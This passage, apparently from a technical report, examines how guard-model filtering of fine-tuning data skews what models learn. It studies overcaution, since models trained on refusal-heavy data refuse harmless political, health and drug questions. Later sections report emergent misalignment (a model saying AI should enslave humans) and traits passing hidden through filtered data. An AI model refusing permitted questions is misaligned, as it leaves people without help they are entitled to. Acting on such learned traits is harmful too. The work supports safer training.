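Filtering only the SFT data would probably weaken a model's recognition of harm less than the pretraining results suggest, because the model has usually read far more harmful text in pretraining than the SFT data contains. If 1 percent of the 2 trillion tokens used to pretrain Llama 2 were harmful, the model would have read 20 billion harmful tokens. An SFT dataset with a million examples of 500 tokens each has 500 million tokens. Removing 2.6 percent of them, the share that Llama Guard 2 flagged in the Tulu 3 mix, would take out 13 million tokens, or about 1/1,500 of the harmful tokens read in pretraining.

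A model has usually still seen many examples of harm after its SFT data is filtered. Even when filtering pretraining data, Longpre and colleagues found that removing 2.3 percent of C4 lowered toxicity identification by only 0.7 percent and did not reduce toxic generation.

Models also seem to retain much of what they learned about harmful text when data is filtered only late in training. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues found that further pretraining on selected text made models less likely to produce toxic language spontaneously, but prompts could still draw it out. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) describes removing toxic data from at least the last stage of training as one of the most promising approaches in that earlier work.

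In Wang and colleagues' experiment, SFT on general instructions improved every model's recognition of toxicity, including that of a model trained on almost no toxic text. This suggests that a model can go through SFT without losing its ability to recognize harm. However, the team did not compare filtered and unfiltered SFT data, so the experiment does not rule out that filtering weakens this ability somewhat.

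Refusal differs from recognition of harm because a model learns much of it in fine-tuning. Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained model on different data mixes, and adding a few hundred safety examples changed it from usually complying with harmful requests to often refusing them. A filter that removed those examples could seriously weaken refusal even if the model's ability to classify harm did not change.

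The pretraining results are more relevant when a developer starts from a model whose pretraining data was heavily filtered. The SFT examples may then be the model's first substantial exposure to some kinds of harm, and removing them could weaken recognition as well as refusal. Fine-tuning may not fully make up for content missing from pretraining. When Maini and colleagues marked harmful passages with a special token in pretraining, the harmful-response rate after mathematics training was about 8 percent, compared with about 30 percent when they introduced the token only in fine-tuning.

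Filtering could hurt developers of guard models the most. Their models need to recognize subtle and disguised harm, and the harshest filter in Longpre and colleagues' experiment did the most damage on difficult examples. A guard model also outputs only a label, so its developers can accept a base model that writes more toxic text if it recognizes such text better.

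## How false positives thin out benign sensitive topics

A guard model with a low average false positive rate can still remove much of the harmless data on a particular subject. Suppose 1 percent of a dataset is about sexual health, and the guard model wrongly flags 30 percent of those examples but only 0.5 percent of everything else. Its overall false positive rate is

0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 0.5% ≈ 0.8%.

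A developer who looks only at the 0.8 percent figure has no reason to suspect that the filter removed nearly a third of the sexual health data.

Published averages can hide high false positive rates on particular subjects. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested 24 systems that screen prompts, and on average they wrongly flagged 1.4 percent of 300 harmless ones. The standard deviation across systems was 4.1 percentage points, so a few must have done much worse than the average. A set of 300 prompts is also too small to measure error rates well on any one subject. If ten of them were about drugs, a guard model that wrongly flags 20 percent of drug questions would have an 11 percent chance of flagging none of the ten.

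A detector's false positive rate also depends on the test prompts. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that HERALD, a detector that follows a prompt through a model's layers, wrongly flagged an average of 1.4 percent of prompts across seven harmless test sets when used with one Mistral model. It flagged no coding or grade-school math problems, but 6.1 percent of the everyday instructions in Alpaca. None of the seven sets focuses on sensitive subjects, where the rate would probably be higher.

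### Measured rates by subject

Some newer work breaks false positives down by subject. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tests LADE, a detector that relies on latent signals from the model it protects. The test used 750 cybersecurity prompts, 1,000 health questions, 1,063 legal questions and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench. The table gives the share that LADE wrongly flagged.

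| Protected model | Law | Security | Health | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.2% | 0.0% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.9% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 12.1% | 4.5% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 1.2% | 8.8% | 13.7% | 22.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.3% | 10.1% | 12.8% | 28.0% |

LADE flagged health questions more often than legal ones with every model, but the share of security questions it flagged ranged from zero to 12 percent depending on the model. If one detector handles a subject well, a developer still can't assume that another won't over-remove it. LADE also works differently from guard models such as Llama Guard, which could flag these questions more or less often.

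López-Ávila and colleagues provide some figures for WildGuard. They built FakeHarm, a dataset of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, by generating 12,175 prompts of 18 types and dropping those that WildGuard classified as harmful. The table shows some of the types.

| Type of prompt | Generated | Rejected by WildGuard | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalism or satire | 95 | 6 | 6.3% |
| Demographic or policy statistics | 80 | 5 | 6.3% |
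| Political metaphors | 1,080 | 38 | 3.5% |
| Harmless foreign concepts that sound dangerous | 765 | 22 | 2.9% |
| Sensitive terms in professional settings | 1,125 | 9 | 0.8% |
| Words with a second, harmless meaning | 3,345 | 26 | 0.8% |
| Historical conflicts and atrocities | 95 | 0 | 0% |
| Fictional characters | 65 | 0 | 0% |
| All 18 types | 12,175 | 157 | 1.3% |

Rates for some types are several times the average, though the two highest are based on only 11 rejected prompts. Some of the 157 may really have been harmful, since the check was meant to catch harmful prompts. The zero rates for history and fiction are encouraging, but those prompts were short and their context was obvious. A long answer about how a massacre was organized, or a graphic scene from a novel, contains much more that a guard model could flag.

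Other filters do wrongly flag such material. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that false positives were most common in the physical harm category, followed by privacy and sexual content. Terms like "bomb" or "Nazi party" in historical or medical discussions often triggered them.

Neither table covers sexual health or support for people who self-harm. A filter can remove good answers about self-harm because of the policy itself, as with Llama Guard's rule about links to health resources. Good medical and legal answers can be removed in a similar way when the policy has a category for specialized advice. That category accounted for most of Llama Guard 2's flags on the Magpie data.

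### GLiGuard's errors and the disputed labels

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) examines individual mistakes to see what makes a guard model flag text. Its model, also called GLiGuard, has only 0.3 billion parameters and produces all its labels in one pass instead of writing them out. Its average F1 on four response test sets is 82.7 percent, about the same as WildGuard's 82.4 percent. On responses to XSTest, which includes many harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, it scores 74.3 percent, compared with 94.7 percent for WildGuard. Two guard models with nearly equal averages can therefore differ greatly on the material where over-removal is most likely.

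In a sample of GLiGuard's errors on prompts from five benchmarks, many false positives contained a word that is alarming only out of context. GLiGuard labeled a question about whether to "charge people for a newsletter" as non-violent crime, a question about the worst part of family gatherings as hate, and a question about asking someone on a date as sexual content. It also made errors on very short messages, such as "Her email inbox," which it labeled a privacy violation.

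Zaratiana and colleagues argue that a notable share of GLiGuard's apparent false positives are errors in the benchmarks, which label as safe a request to find a hit man and the question "How much is a fatal dose?" They conclude that the model's actual false positive rate is lower than its benchmark scores indicate. This is plausible, but they were judging their own model and did not publish counts of the labeling errors or the model's own errors, so we don't know how much lower the rate is.

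The fatal-dose question also shows why a response filter should not rely on the prompt. A nurse, a worried parent or a suicidal person might ask it. A reply that checks whether the user is safe and gives a poison helpline number is what a developer would want in the training data, even if the question is alarming.

Benchmarks can also label benign prompts as unsafe. One does so for a request for Frodo Baggins's driver's license number. In OpenAI's moderation benchmark, the "unsafe" prompts that GLiGuard missed and the team examined were all first-person accounts of injury or self-harm. A guard model that agreed with those labels would score better on the benchmark, but as a filter it would remove conversations in which people describe what happened to them. A developer who wants a model to respond well to these people should prefer a guard model that keeps such conversations.

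### Dialects and languages

Most of the evidence on dialects predates today's guard models and concerns classifiers for offensive language on social media. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews this history. Work from 2018 showed that classifiers can wrongly learn to treat identity terms as signs of toxicity when those terms appear disproportionately in abusive training examples. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same kind of bias that year in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

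Part of the problem came from the annotators. They were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap's team told them its likely dialect. A guard model trained on labels made without that context could repeat the mistake.

Recent results suggest that language classifiers in general still have this bias. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested models that detect emotions in tweets, using labels from annotators fluent in African American Vernacular English. One popular model wrongly detected anger in 60 percent of tweets in that dialect, compared with 25 percent of those in General American English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were on average 4 percent less accurate on African American Language than on White Mainstream English and often preferred the latter. If a developer uses a guard model to remove unsafe responses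 and a reward model to choose among the rest, both steps could be biased against text in the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that filters also remove a disproportionate amount of African American Language from pretraining data. None of these results gives a false positive rate for a current guard model, but they are a good reason to measure one.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing content filters focus mainly on English. That does not necessarily lead to more false positives in other languages. Llama Guard 4, for example, flagged a smaller share of safe responses in other languages than in English, though it also missed more of the unsafe ones. A guard model that is stricter with unfamiliar text could instead flag more safe responses in those languages and miss fewer unsafe ones.

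### From the filter to the model's behavior

False positives change both the amount of data and the balance between answers and refusals. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 answers to harmless questions about drugs and 500 refusals of harmful ones, so answers make up 67 percent of the drug examples. If the guard model flags 30 percent of the answers and none of the refusals, 700 answers remain and their share falls to 58 percent.

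The change is much larger under the five-sample rule, which keeps a prompt only if all five responses pass. If each response to a harmless question passes with probability 0.7, and the five verdicts are independent, all five pass with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. Only 168 answers remain alongside the 500 refusals, so answers fall to 25 percent of the total.

In general, filtering multiplies the ratio of answers to refusals by (1 − f)^k, where f is the false positive rate on the topic and k is the number of responses that must pass. The table applies this to the same 1,000 answers and 500 refusals.

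| False positive rate on the topic | Answers left, one pass | Share of topic | Answers left, five passes | Share of topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 970 | 66% | 859 | 63% |
| 10% | 900 | 64% | 590 | 54% |
| 30% | 700 | 58% | 168 | 25% |

The bottom row shows a bad case, with a false positive rate slightly above the highest in the LADE test. At 10 percent, which is closer to the worst results for health and security, one filtering pass barely changes the balance.

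Assuming that flags are independent also makes the five-sample rule look worse than it probably is. If a guard model reacts to a word in the question, it may flag all five responses to some questions and none to others. If every question follows this pattern, the rule removes only 30 percent of the questions, as a single check does. Suppose instead that the guard model flags half of the responses to half of the questions, and 10 percent of the responses to the rest. The average flag rate is still 30 percent, but about 311 answers survive, or 38 percent of the topic.

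The other assumption is that refusals always pass the filter. Some guard models are more likely to flag a safe response when the prompt is unsafe, so they may remove refusals too. If they removed 30 percent of both refusals and helpful answers, the topic would have fewer examples but the same ratio of answers to refusals.

A model that mostly sees refusals on a topic may learn to refuse the topic itself. López-Ávila and colleagues found fairly direct evidence of this. They trained two models on 40,293 refusals of harmful political requests and 5,000 answers to general harmless prompts. Both models refused many factual political questions, such as what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy. The team repeated the training with 5,000 answers to harmless political questions added.

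| | Qwen3-8B | R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmless political questions | 53.0% → 4.6% | 82.0% → 28.7% |
| Refusal of harmful political requests | 90.6% → 87.8% | 85.3% → 81.0% |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 13.2% → 13.2% | 18.0% → 19.2% |

Before the addition, Qwen3-8B refused about half of the harmless political questions but only 13 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts. The general answers evidently did not teach the model to handle harmless political questions. XSTest results barely reflected the problem or the fix, so a developer needs a separate test for each topic where the filter might remove harmless examples.

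The repair also makes the thinning example less worrying. After the addition, answers made up only 11 percent of the political data, yet Qwen3-8B refused few harmless questions. The number and variety of answers may matter more than their share. But the test questions closely resembled the added ones, and the training method kept the model's behavior on harmless prompts close to the original model's. Ordinary SFT on a similar mix might leave more over-refusal.

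Researchers have shown separately that detectors make more mistakes on some topics and that models trained on a topic's refusals without its answers refuse harmless questions. The link between these findings is inferred from arithmetic. A direct test would train the same model on three versions of a dataset (unfiltered, filtered, and filtered with only the false positives restored) and compare refusals by topic.

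### Short requests in a multilingual dataset

A similar imbalance can affect a form of request instead of a topic. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built a safety dataset in 44 languages from 2,500 harmful English prompts. Their pipeline replaces the harmful words with labeled blanks and translates the template. It then fills the blanks with harmful terms to make prompts the model should refuse, or with harmless terms to make prompts it should answer. Language models judge the results.

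This method produces a harmless counterpart for many harmful prompts, and the safety data contains nearly as many answers as refusals. Neuwinger and colleagues also added 25,103 short harmless requests with answers, because short requests that begin with words like "Write" or "Explain" would otherwise have appeared almost only with refusals. Someone checking only the overall balance would have missed this gap, since answers would still have made up about 46 percent of the safety data without the added requests.

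The team did not train a model without the short requests, so the benefit of adding them is unmeasured. The gap also came from the way the team built the data, not from a guard model's false positives. Still, the team considered a local imbalance serious enough to correct, even in a large and carefully balanced dataset.

The results also show why over-refusal needs testing in more than one language. The team fine-tuned several models on the safety data and general instructions, then applied DPO to favor helpful answers over needless refusals. The table gives the share of harmless prompts refused before training, after SFT and after DPO. The prompts come from templates based on HarmBench.

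| Model | English | Average of 60 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 20.8% → 10.2% → 6.2% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% → 6.4% → 5.8% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 10.3% → 10.3% → 10.1% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% |

After SFT, Olmo's average over-refusal across languages rose tenfold, but an English test would have shown no change. Its rate of harmful responses across languages also fell, from 21.5 to 4.3 percent. DPO removed most of the added over-refusal in Llama but left much of it in Olmo.

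These rates probably overstate the problem. Human raters who reviewed a sample of the prompts agreed with 91 percent of the harmful labels but only 65 percent of the harmless ones, often because a softened prompt still seemed harmful to them. A second judge found that most of the refusals added by SFT were partial or hedged rather than outright.

### Adding harmless examples back

The most thoroughly tested fix is to add harmless questions that sound dangerous, with answers, to the fine-tuning data. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides about 16,000 such questions in 44 safety categories. One language model writes a question meant to provoke a refusal without being harmful, and a second judges whether it is unsafe. Several other models then try to answer it. The question stays only if at least one refuses and a final check confirms it is harmless. The team balanced the categories,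 and people reviewed the 1,100 questions in the test set.

The training responses answer the safe reading of a question in detail and explain the concern about the unsafe one. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,300 of these examples combined with 12,000 from the Tulu 3 mix. The table compares the results with those from training on the Tulu 3 examples alone.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
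|---|---|---|
| Useful responses, FalseReject | 57.4% → 98.8% | 65.5% → 99.2% |
| Useful responses, OR-Bench | 44.6% → 64.7% | 53.3% → 77.5% |
| Safe responses, StrongReject | 99.4% → 99.7% | 99.4% → 100.0% |

The FalseReject scores are less informative than the OR-Bench scores, because the FalseReject test resembles the training data and counts a partial answer with a warning as useful. OR-Bench is a separate set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, so gains of 20 to 24 points there are good evidence that the training generalizes. The models did not become less safe on StrongReject.

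FakeHarm takes a similar approach but checks its examples with a guard model, WildGuard, which rejected 157 prompts. López-Ávila and colleagues also discarded any prompts that the target model refused, which left 11,955. Adding these to training on political refusals reduced over-refusal on XSTest. The effect on safety is less clear, because the paper's text reports fewer harmful responses but a figure caption reports more.

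The first check also limits which gaps FakeHarm can fill, because it kept only prompts that WildGuard accepts. The 157 rejected prompts may have included harmless ones of the kind a WildGuard filter would remove from other datasets. A developer filling the gaps left by one guard model should check the new examples with a different model or with human reviewers.

With quotas, a developer can do this kind of repair routinely, by counting the answers and refusals on each sensitive topic before and after filtering and then restoring the lost balance. In the drug example, that means adding 300 answers or removing 150 refusals. If the same guard model tests the new answers, the developer needs to generate about 430 to get 300 that pass. Those 300 are likely to be the blander ones, so the quota restores the count but not necessarily the useful detail. FalseReject comes closest to using quotas, but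 Zhang and colleagues did not separately test the effect of balancing the categories.

### Changing the filter

Developers can also prevent some of the loss by setting a separate threshold for each harm category. Wrongly deleting an answer about medication may matter more than keeping some mediocre medical advice, which justifies a high threshold for that category. A low threshold makes more sense for instructions on making weapons. The bluntest option is to ignore a category altogether. Without the specialized-advice category, Llama Guard 2 would have flagged about 0.24 percent of Magpie-Air instead of 0.87 percent. That would keep up to 19,000 more examples, including any dangerous advice among them.

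GLiGuard scores each harm category separately, but Zaratiana and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 throughout, so their results don't show how much separate thresholds would help. When any category could override a "safe" label from the main classifier, F1 rose by 3.2 points on HarmBench and 4.3 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of clearly harmful prompts. It fell by 4.0 points on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which contains more ambiguous material.

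The same logic applies to adding a second classifier. If two guard models each wrongly flag 10 percent of the harmless answers on a topic, and their errors are independent, dropping every answer that either model flags removes 19 percent of the harmless ones, while dropping only those that both flag removes 1 percent. But if each model catches 90 percent of the unsafe answers, requiring both to flag an answer catches only 81 percent. The reduction in false positives is also likely to be smaller on sensitive topics, where the same words may mislead both models.

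People can review the cases that remain in dispute. Reading 100 flagged answers on each sensitive topic is enough to tell whether most of them are harmless. Agreement on Neuwinger's harmless prompts was only 65 percent, though, so review won't settle every case. Reviewers need the written policy, and those reading dialects or less-served languages need to be fluent in them.

### Whether over-removal is an acceptable price

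There is a good case for losing some harmless examples to remove harmful ones. SFT datasets are large, and the model has probably learned the facts about medicine or history in pretraining. In the example at the start of this section, the sexual health examples that the guard model removed made up only 0.3 percent of the dataset. Repairing over-refusal also takes little data, since 1,300 examples were enough to reduce it substantially in Zhang's experiments.

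The reply is weaker when the developer never checks individual topics. The loss then falls mostly on people who ask about sexual health, drugs or self-harm, or who write in a dialect that the guard model misreads. A needless refusal can also be dangerous, for example when someone asks which medicines not to combine. Knowledge from pretraining doesn't help that person if fine-tuning has taught the model to refuse.

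How much over-removal is acceptable also depends on how many more unsafe examples the stricter filter removes and how harmful they are. In the earlier example with three thresholds, moving from the middle threshold to the low one removed about 114 more safe examples for each additional unsafe one. If all the lost safe examples came from a single topic with 1,000 harmless answers, removing nine more unsafe examples would eliminate all of that topic's harmless answers. A developer might accept that loss to remove detailed weapons instructions, but it would not be worth it to remove mediocre medical advice.

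## What a "safe" verdict does not establish

A guard model classifies a text by its content, but a developer who filters training data wants to know how a model will behave after training on it. Harmful content usually predicts harmful behavior, since training on examples of compliance with harmful requests tends to make a model comply with them. But training on data that a guard model labels safe can still make a model less safe, and a developer who tests the trained model with the same guard model may not notice.

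### Unsafe examples hidden in ordinary data

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, tested whether guard models can find a few unsafe examples in a large dataset, and whether deleting what they find makes the trained model safer. The team started with 41,573 conversations from UltraChat, a heavily filtered public SFT dataset. They added 224 examples with unsafe prompts from ToxicChat, 127 with safe responses and 97 with unsafe ones. The examples with unsafe responses made up about 0.23 percent of the resulting 41,797. A second version of the dataset used 121 safe and 65 unsafe responses to XSTest prompts, taken from XSTest-Response.

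For each method, the team deleted the 100 training examples that the method ranked as most unsafe, then retrained Llama-3-8B and tested it on held-out unsafe prompts. DABUF is the team's own method.

| Method used to choose the 100 deletions | Unsafe among the 100, ToxicChat | Harmful responses, ToxicChat | Unsafe among the 100, XSTest-Response | Harmful responses, XSTest-Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
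| Nothing deleted | – | 93.3% | – | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 33 | 90.0% | 57 | 50% |
| WildGuard | 46 | 90.0% | 59 | 15% |
| DABUF | 51 | 86.7% | 57 | 5% |
| UltraChat only | – | 66.7% | – | 0% |

On ToxicChat, deleting the guard models' top 100 examples barely helped. The simplest explanation is that most of the unsafe examples remained, since Llama Guard 3 left 64 of the 97 and WildGuard left 51. The result is therefore better evidence of missed unsafe content than of a gap between content and effect. Some of the misses may be disagreements about labels, because Pan and colleagues used ToxicChat's "jailbreak" label to mark unsafe responses.

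The XSTest-Response result is better evidence of such a gap. Llama Guard 3 and DABUF found the same number of unsafe examples, yet the model's harmful-response rate was 50 percent after Llama Guard 3's deletions and 5 percent after DABUF's. Either the few unsafe examples that Llama Guard 3 missed were unusually damaging, or the harmless examples it deleted would have reduced harmful responses.

Chance is a third possibility, because the tests were tiny, with 30 prompts for ToxicChat and 20 for XSTest-Response. On ToxicChat, DABUF and the guard models differ by one response. On XSTest-Response they differ by nine, which is harder to attribute to chance, though a second training run could still change that gap. It is also odd that using Llama Guard 3 to delete 57 of the 65 unsafe examples made no difference.

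The comparison with clean data is also flawed, because training on UltraChat alone leaves out the safe responses to unsafe prompts as well as the unsafe ones. This may explain why another model, Gemma-2-9B, unexpectedly gave harmful responses to more of the ToxicChat prompts after training on UltraChat alone (83.3 percent) than after DABUF filtering (66.7 percent). The filtered data still contained unsafe examples, but it also contained refusals.

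### Tracing harmful behavior back to training examples

DABUF estimates what training on an example would do to the model. It uses gradients, which show how a small change to each of the model's weights would change the loss on an example. Training on an example z moves the weights in the direction that lowers its loss. If g_z is the gradient for z and g_target is the gradient for a set of known unsafe responses, a small training step on z changes the loss on the unsafe responses by about

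−η × (g_target · g_z),

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. When the two gradients point in similar directions, the step on z lowers the loss on the unsafe responses too, so the model becomes more likely to write them. DABUF ranks examples by the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

influence(z) = η × cos(g_target, g_z).

In a model with only two weights, two examples with gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a cosine similarity of 0.96, so training on one would also teach most of the other. If the second gradient were (4, −3), the cosine would be 0, and training on one example would have almost no effect on the other. Real gradients have millions of entries or more, and Pan and colleagues compress them to 8,192 numbers.

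DABUF's performance depends heavily on the choice of target. With the model's own harmful responses as the target, it did worse than either guard model on ToxicChat, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 4.7 percent for Llama-3-8B. Long responses consist mostly of ordinary words like "and" and "the", whose gradients were of little use for finding unsafe examples, while gradients from words like "poison" and "weapon" worked better.

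The team therefore ran Llama Guard 3 over the training data, had people check the flagged examples (fewer than 200), and used the confirmed ones as the target. This raised the area to 52.0 percent, compared with 30.3 percent for Llama Guard 3 and 44.5 percent for WildGuard. But this method gave DABUF human labels that the guard models lacked. The ToxicChat target had 30 examples by default, all from the training set that DABUF was ranking, so some of DABUF's 51 hits may be examples that people had already confirmed.

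DABUF is more clearly useful for harms outside a guard model's categories. In another experiment, the team added 150 biographies of female physicians mislabeled as nurses to 10,000 short biographies labeled by occupation. None of these texts is unsafe by itself, and the harm comes from the pattern across them. Of DABUF's 100 highest-ranked examples, 61 were mislabeled when it used Llama-3-8B and 67 when it used Gemma-2-9B. Deleting those 100 examples reduced the gap between how often the model recognized male and female physicians from 0.16 to 0.14 for Llama and from 0.08 to 0.02 for Gemma.

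### How harmless examples weaken refusals

Even if a filter removes every unsafe example, fine-tuning on the remaining data can weaken a model's refusals. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, two public sets of ordinary instructions. Llama 3 8B gave harmful responses to 3.5 percent of HarmBench prompts before fine-tuning, 21.5 percent after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 77.5 percent after fine-tuning on Dolly.

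To find out why, the team measured two directions in Llama 3's activations, one that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and one that separates compliant responses from refusals. The two directions were almost at right angles in the middle layers. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the model's activations on harmful prompts moved far along the compliance direction but only slightly along the harmfulness direction. Harmful and harmless prompts were still easy to tell apart in its activations.

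The model could apparently still recognize harm but had become more likely to comply with harmful requests. That fits the earlier evidence that recognition and refusal are separate abilities. It also makes sense given the data, since nearly every example in an ordinary instruction dataset shows an assistant doing what the user asked, and each example on its own contains nothing for a guard model to flag.

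### Ranking examples by internal representations

If harmless examples differ in how much they encourage compliance, a developer could remove those that encourage it most. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method, LARF, that does this in three steps.

1. **Find the layer most involved in refusal.** The team strengthens or weakens each layer's weights by 10 or 20 percent and counts how many harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts the model refuses. The layer with the largest effect was the 13th in Llama 3 and the 18th in Qwen2.5.
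2. **Build two reference points.** The team averages that layer's representations of harmful prompts paired with refusals, then does the same for the prompts paired with harmful answers.
3. **Score each training example.** The score is the example's similarity to the harmful answers minus its similarity to the refusals.

DataShield also picks one layer, but it looks at the change that an example asks of the model:

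score = (h(training response) − h(model's own response)) · v.

Here h is the average representation of a response, and v is the compliance direction. A response that is more compliant than what the model would have written gets a high score. Generating the model's own response to every prompt would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues use the model's representation at the end of the prompt instead. They found a correlation above 0.9 between average scores for groups of responses and GPT-4's ratings of compliance, but this doesn't show that the scores are accurate for single examples.

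They then fine-tuned models on only the 1,000 examples that each method ranked riskiest, or only the 1,000 it ranked safest. For comparison, they ranked the same data by Llama Guard 3's probability that an example was unsafe. The table gives harmful-response rates on HarmBench, first for models trained on the riskiest examples and then for models trained on the safest.

| Model and data | Random 1,000 | Llama Guard 3 | LARF | DataShield |
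|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 18.5% | 25.0% / 13.5% | 32.0% / 1.0% | 51.5% / 1.0% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 20.0% | 84.5% / 54.5% | 86.0% / 3.5% | 86.5% / 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 14.0% | 19.5% / 11.0% | 30.0% / 0.0% | 32.0% / 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 13.0% | 38.0% / 48.0% | 77.0% / 2.5% | 85.0% / 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.0% | 22.0% / 11.0% | 24.5% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 10.5% | 83.5% / 36.0% | 78.5% / 9.5% | 88.0% / 8.5% |

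Llama Guard 3's scores were of some use for finding damaging examples, but they were a poor guide to which examples were safe to train on. The examples it scored as riskiest always did more damage than random ones, and on Qwen2.5 they did about as much damage as those LARF selected. On Dolly, however, training on the 1,000 examples it scored as safest made all three models much more harmful than training on random examples did. Llama Guard 3 also graded the responses in this test, which if anything should have helped its own ranking.

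The random baseline is uncertain. Li and colleagues ran the same kind of test with 1,000 random Dolly examples and got rates of 36 to 51 percent on HarmBench, compared with 10.5 to 20 percent here. Against their baselines, Llama Guard 3's safest examples were roughly as damaging as random ones. With either set of baselines, a low guard score was not a reliable sign that an example was safe to train on, while low scores from LARF and DataShield were much better indicators.

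### The cost of dropping a fifth of the data

In practice a developer would delete the riskiest examples and train on the rest, as Zhang and colleagues did after removing the top 20 percent of their 10,000 examples. With DataShield, Llama 3.1's harmful-response rate on HarmBench was 14.5 percent instead of 47.5 percent after training on Alpaca, and 37.5 percent instead of 80.0 percent after training on Dolly. With LARF, the rates were 18.0 percent for Alpaca and 52.0 percent for Dolly. Even with DataShield, the Dolly model was far more harmful than the original model, whose rate was 9.5 percent.

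These improvements are large, but the experiment did not include a model trained after deleting 20 percent at random. That matters because the amount of data affects safety too. Llama 3.1's rate on HarmBench was 13 percent after 1,000 random Dolly examples and 80 percent after 10,000. Deleting 2,000 examples at random might therefore have helped a little, though probably not by 40 points. The results table also contains identical sets of three scores for different models in two places, which look like copying errors, so the exact figures deserve some caution. (The Llama 3.1 figures above are not among the duplicates.)

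Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each of three specialized datasets and deleted 2,000 from each, either at random or by LARF score. GPT-4o then rated responses to DirectHarm4, a set of direct harmful requests. The table shows the share of responses that received the worst rating, first for random deletion and then for LARF.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
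| Coding | 28.00% → 22.00% | 14.50% → 10.25% | 37.50% → 31.50% |
| Medical questions | 29.25% → 28.75% | 11.00% → 10.25% | 25.75% → 20.50% |
| Mathematics | 18.75% → 18.00% | 14.50% → 14.50% | 26.25% → 25.50% |

LARF was never worse than random deletion, but the average rate fell only from 22.8 to 20.1 percent, and most of the gains came from the coding data. Specialized datasets may contain fewer of the long, open-ended answers that LARF identifies as most damaging in Alpaca and Dolly, so LARF has less to remove.

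The method's main drawback is that deleting those long answers also removes much of the detailed help that people want from a chatbot. In Alpaca, the 1,000 examples that LARF ranked as riskiest had average responses of 333 to 354 tokens, depending on the model, compared with 138 for the whole dataset. More than half were lists of points. In Dolly, DataShield ranked brainstorming and open-ended questions as risky, and classification and information extraction as safe. One of its highest-ranked examples was an answer to "What are your views on parenting?" If the deleted fifth had responses twice as long as average, it would contain 40 percent of the response tokens.

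Task scores in Li's experiment stayed within about one point of those after random deletion. But both models were trained with 2,000 examples removed, so the comparison does not measure how removing that many examples affected the scores. The tests also covered code, medicine and mathematics, so they might have missed a loss of conversational skill.

Always deleting the riskiest fifth of a dataset also removes examples when none of them are harmful. In a million examples, this rule deletes 200,000, whereas a guard model that flagged 2.6 percent, as Llama Guard 2 did with the Tulu 3 mix, would delete 26,000. The ranking also depends on the model, so a developer has to repeat it for each new one, though this is quick. DataShield took half an hour to rank 10,000 Alpaca examples on one GPU, and LARF took ten minutes.

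### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

Two lines of work from 2025 found stronger mismatches between what training data contains and what models learn from it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to coding. This did not happen when the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. The code was much the same in both cases, so a filter that reads only the response would have little basis for telling the two datasets apart.

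Turner, Soligo and colleagues later reproduced the effect in small open models, using bad medical advice among other data. A guard model might flag some of that advice, but it is unlikely to flag a working program with a subtle security flaw.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number in the right format. A second model trained on the remaining sequences still became much more likely to name the owl as its favorite animal. Misalignment also passed through filtered numbers. No content filter could have caught this, because the sequences contained nothing related to the traits.

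The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different base models. This limits the danger for a developer who buys synthetic data generated by an unrelated model, but rejection sampling usually uses data from the model itself or a close relative. A model trained on its own responses has no new trait to pick up, but safe responses from a modified copy could also pass on the copy's other traits. Nobody has shown this for ordinary safety data, so it is a reason to test the trained model broadly rather than to avoid the method.

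### When the filter is also the judge

A developer can find many of these problems by testing the finished model, but if the guard model that filtered the data also grades the test, the test will have the same blind spots as the filter.

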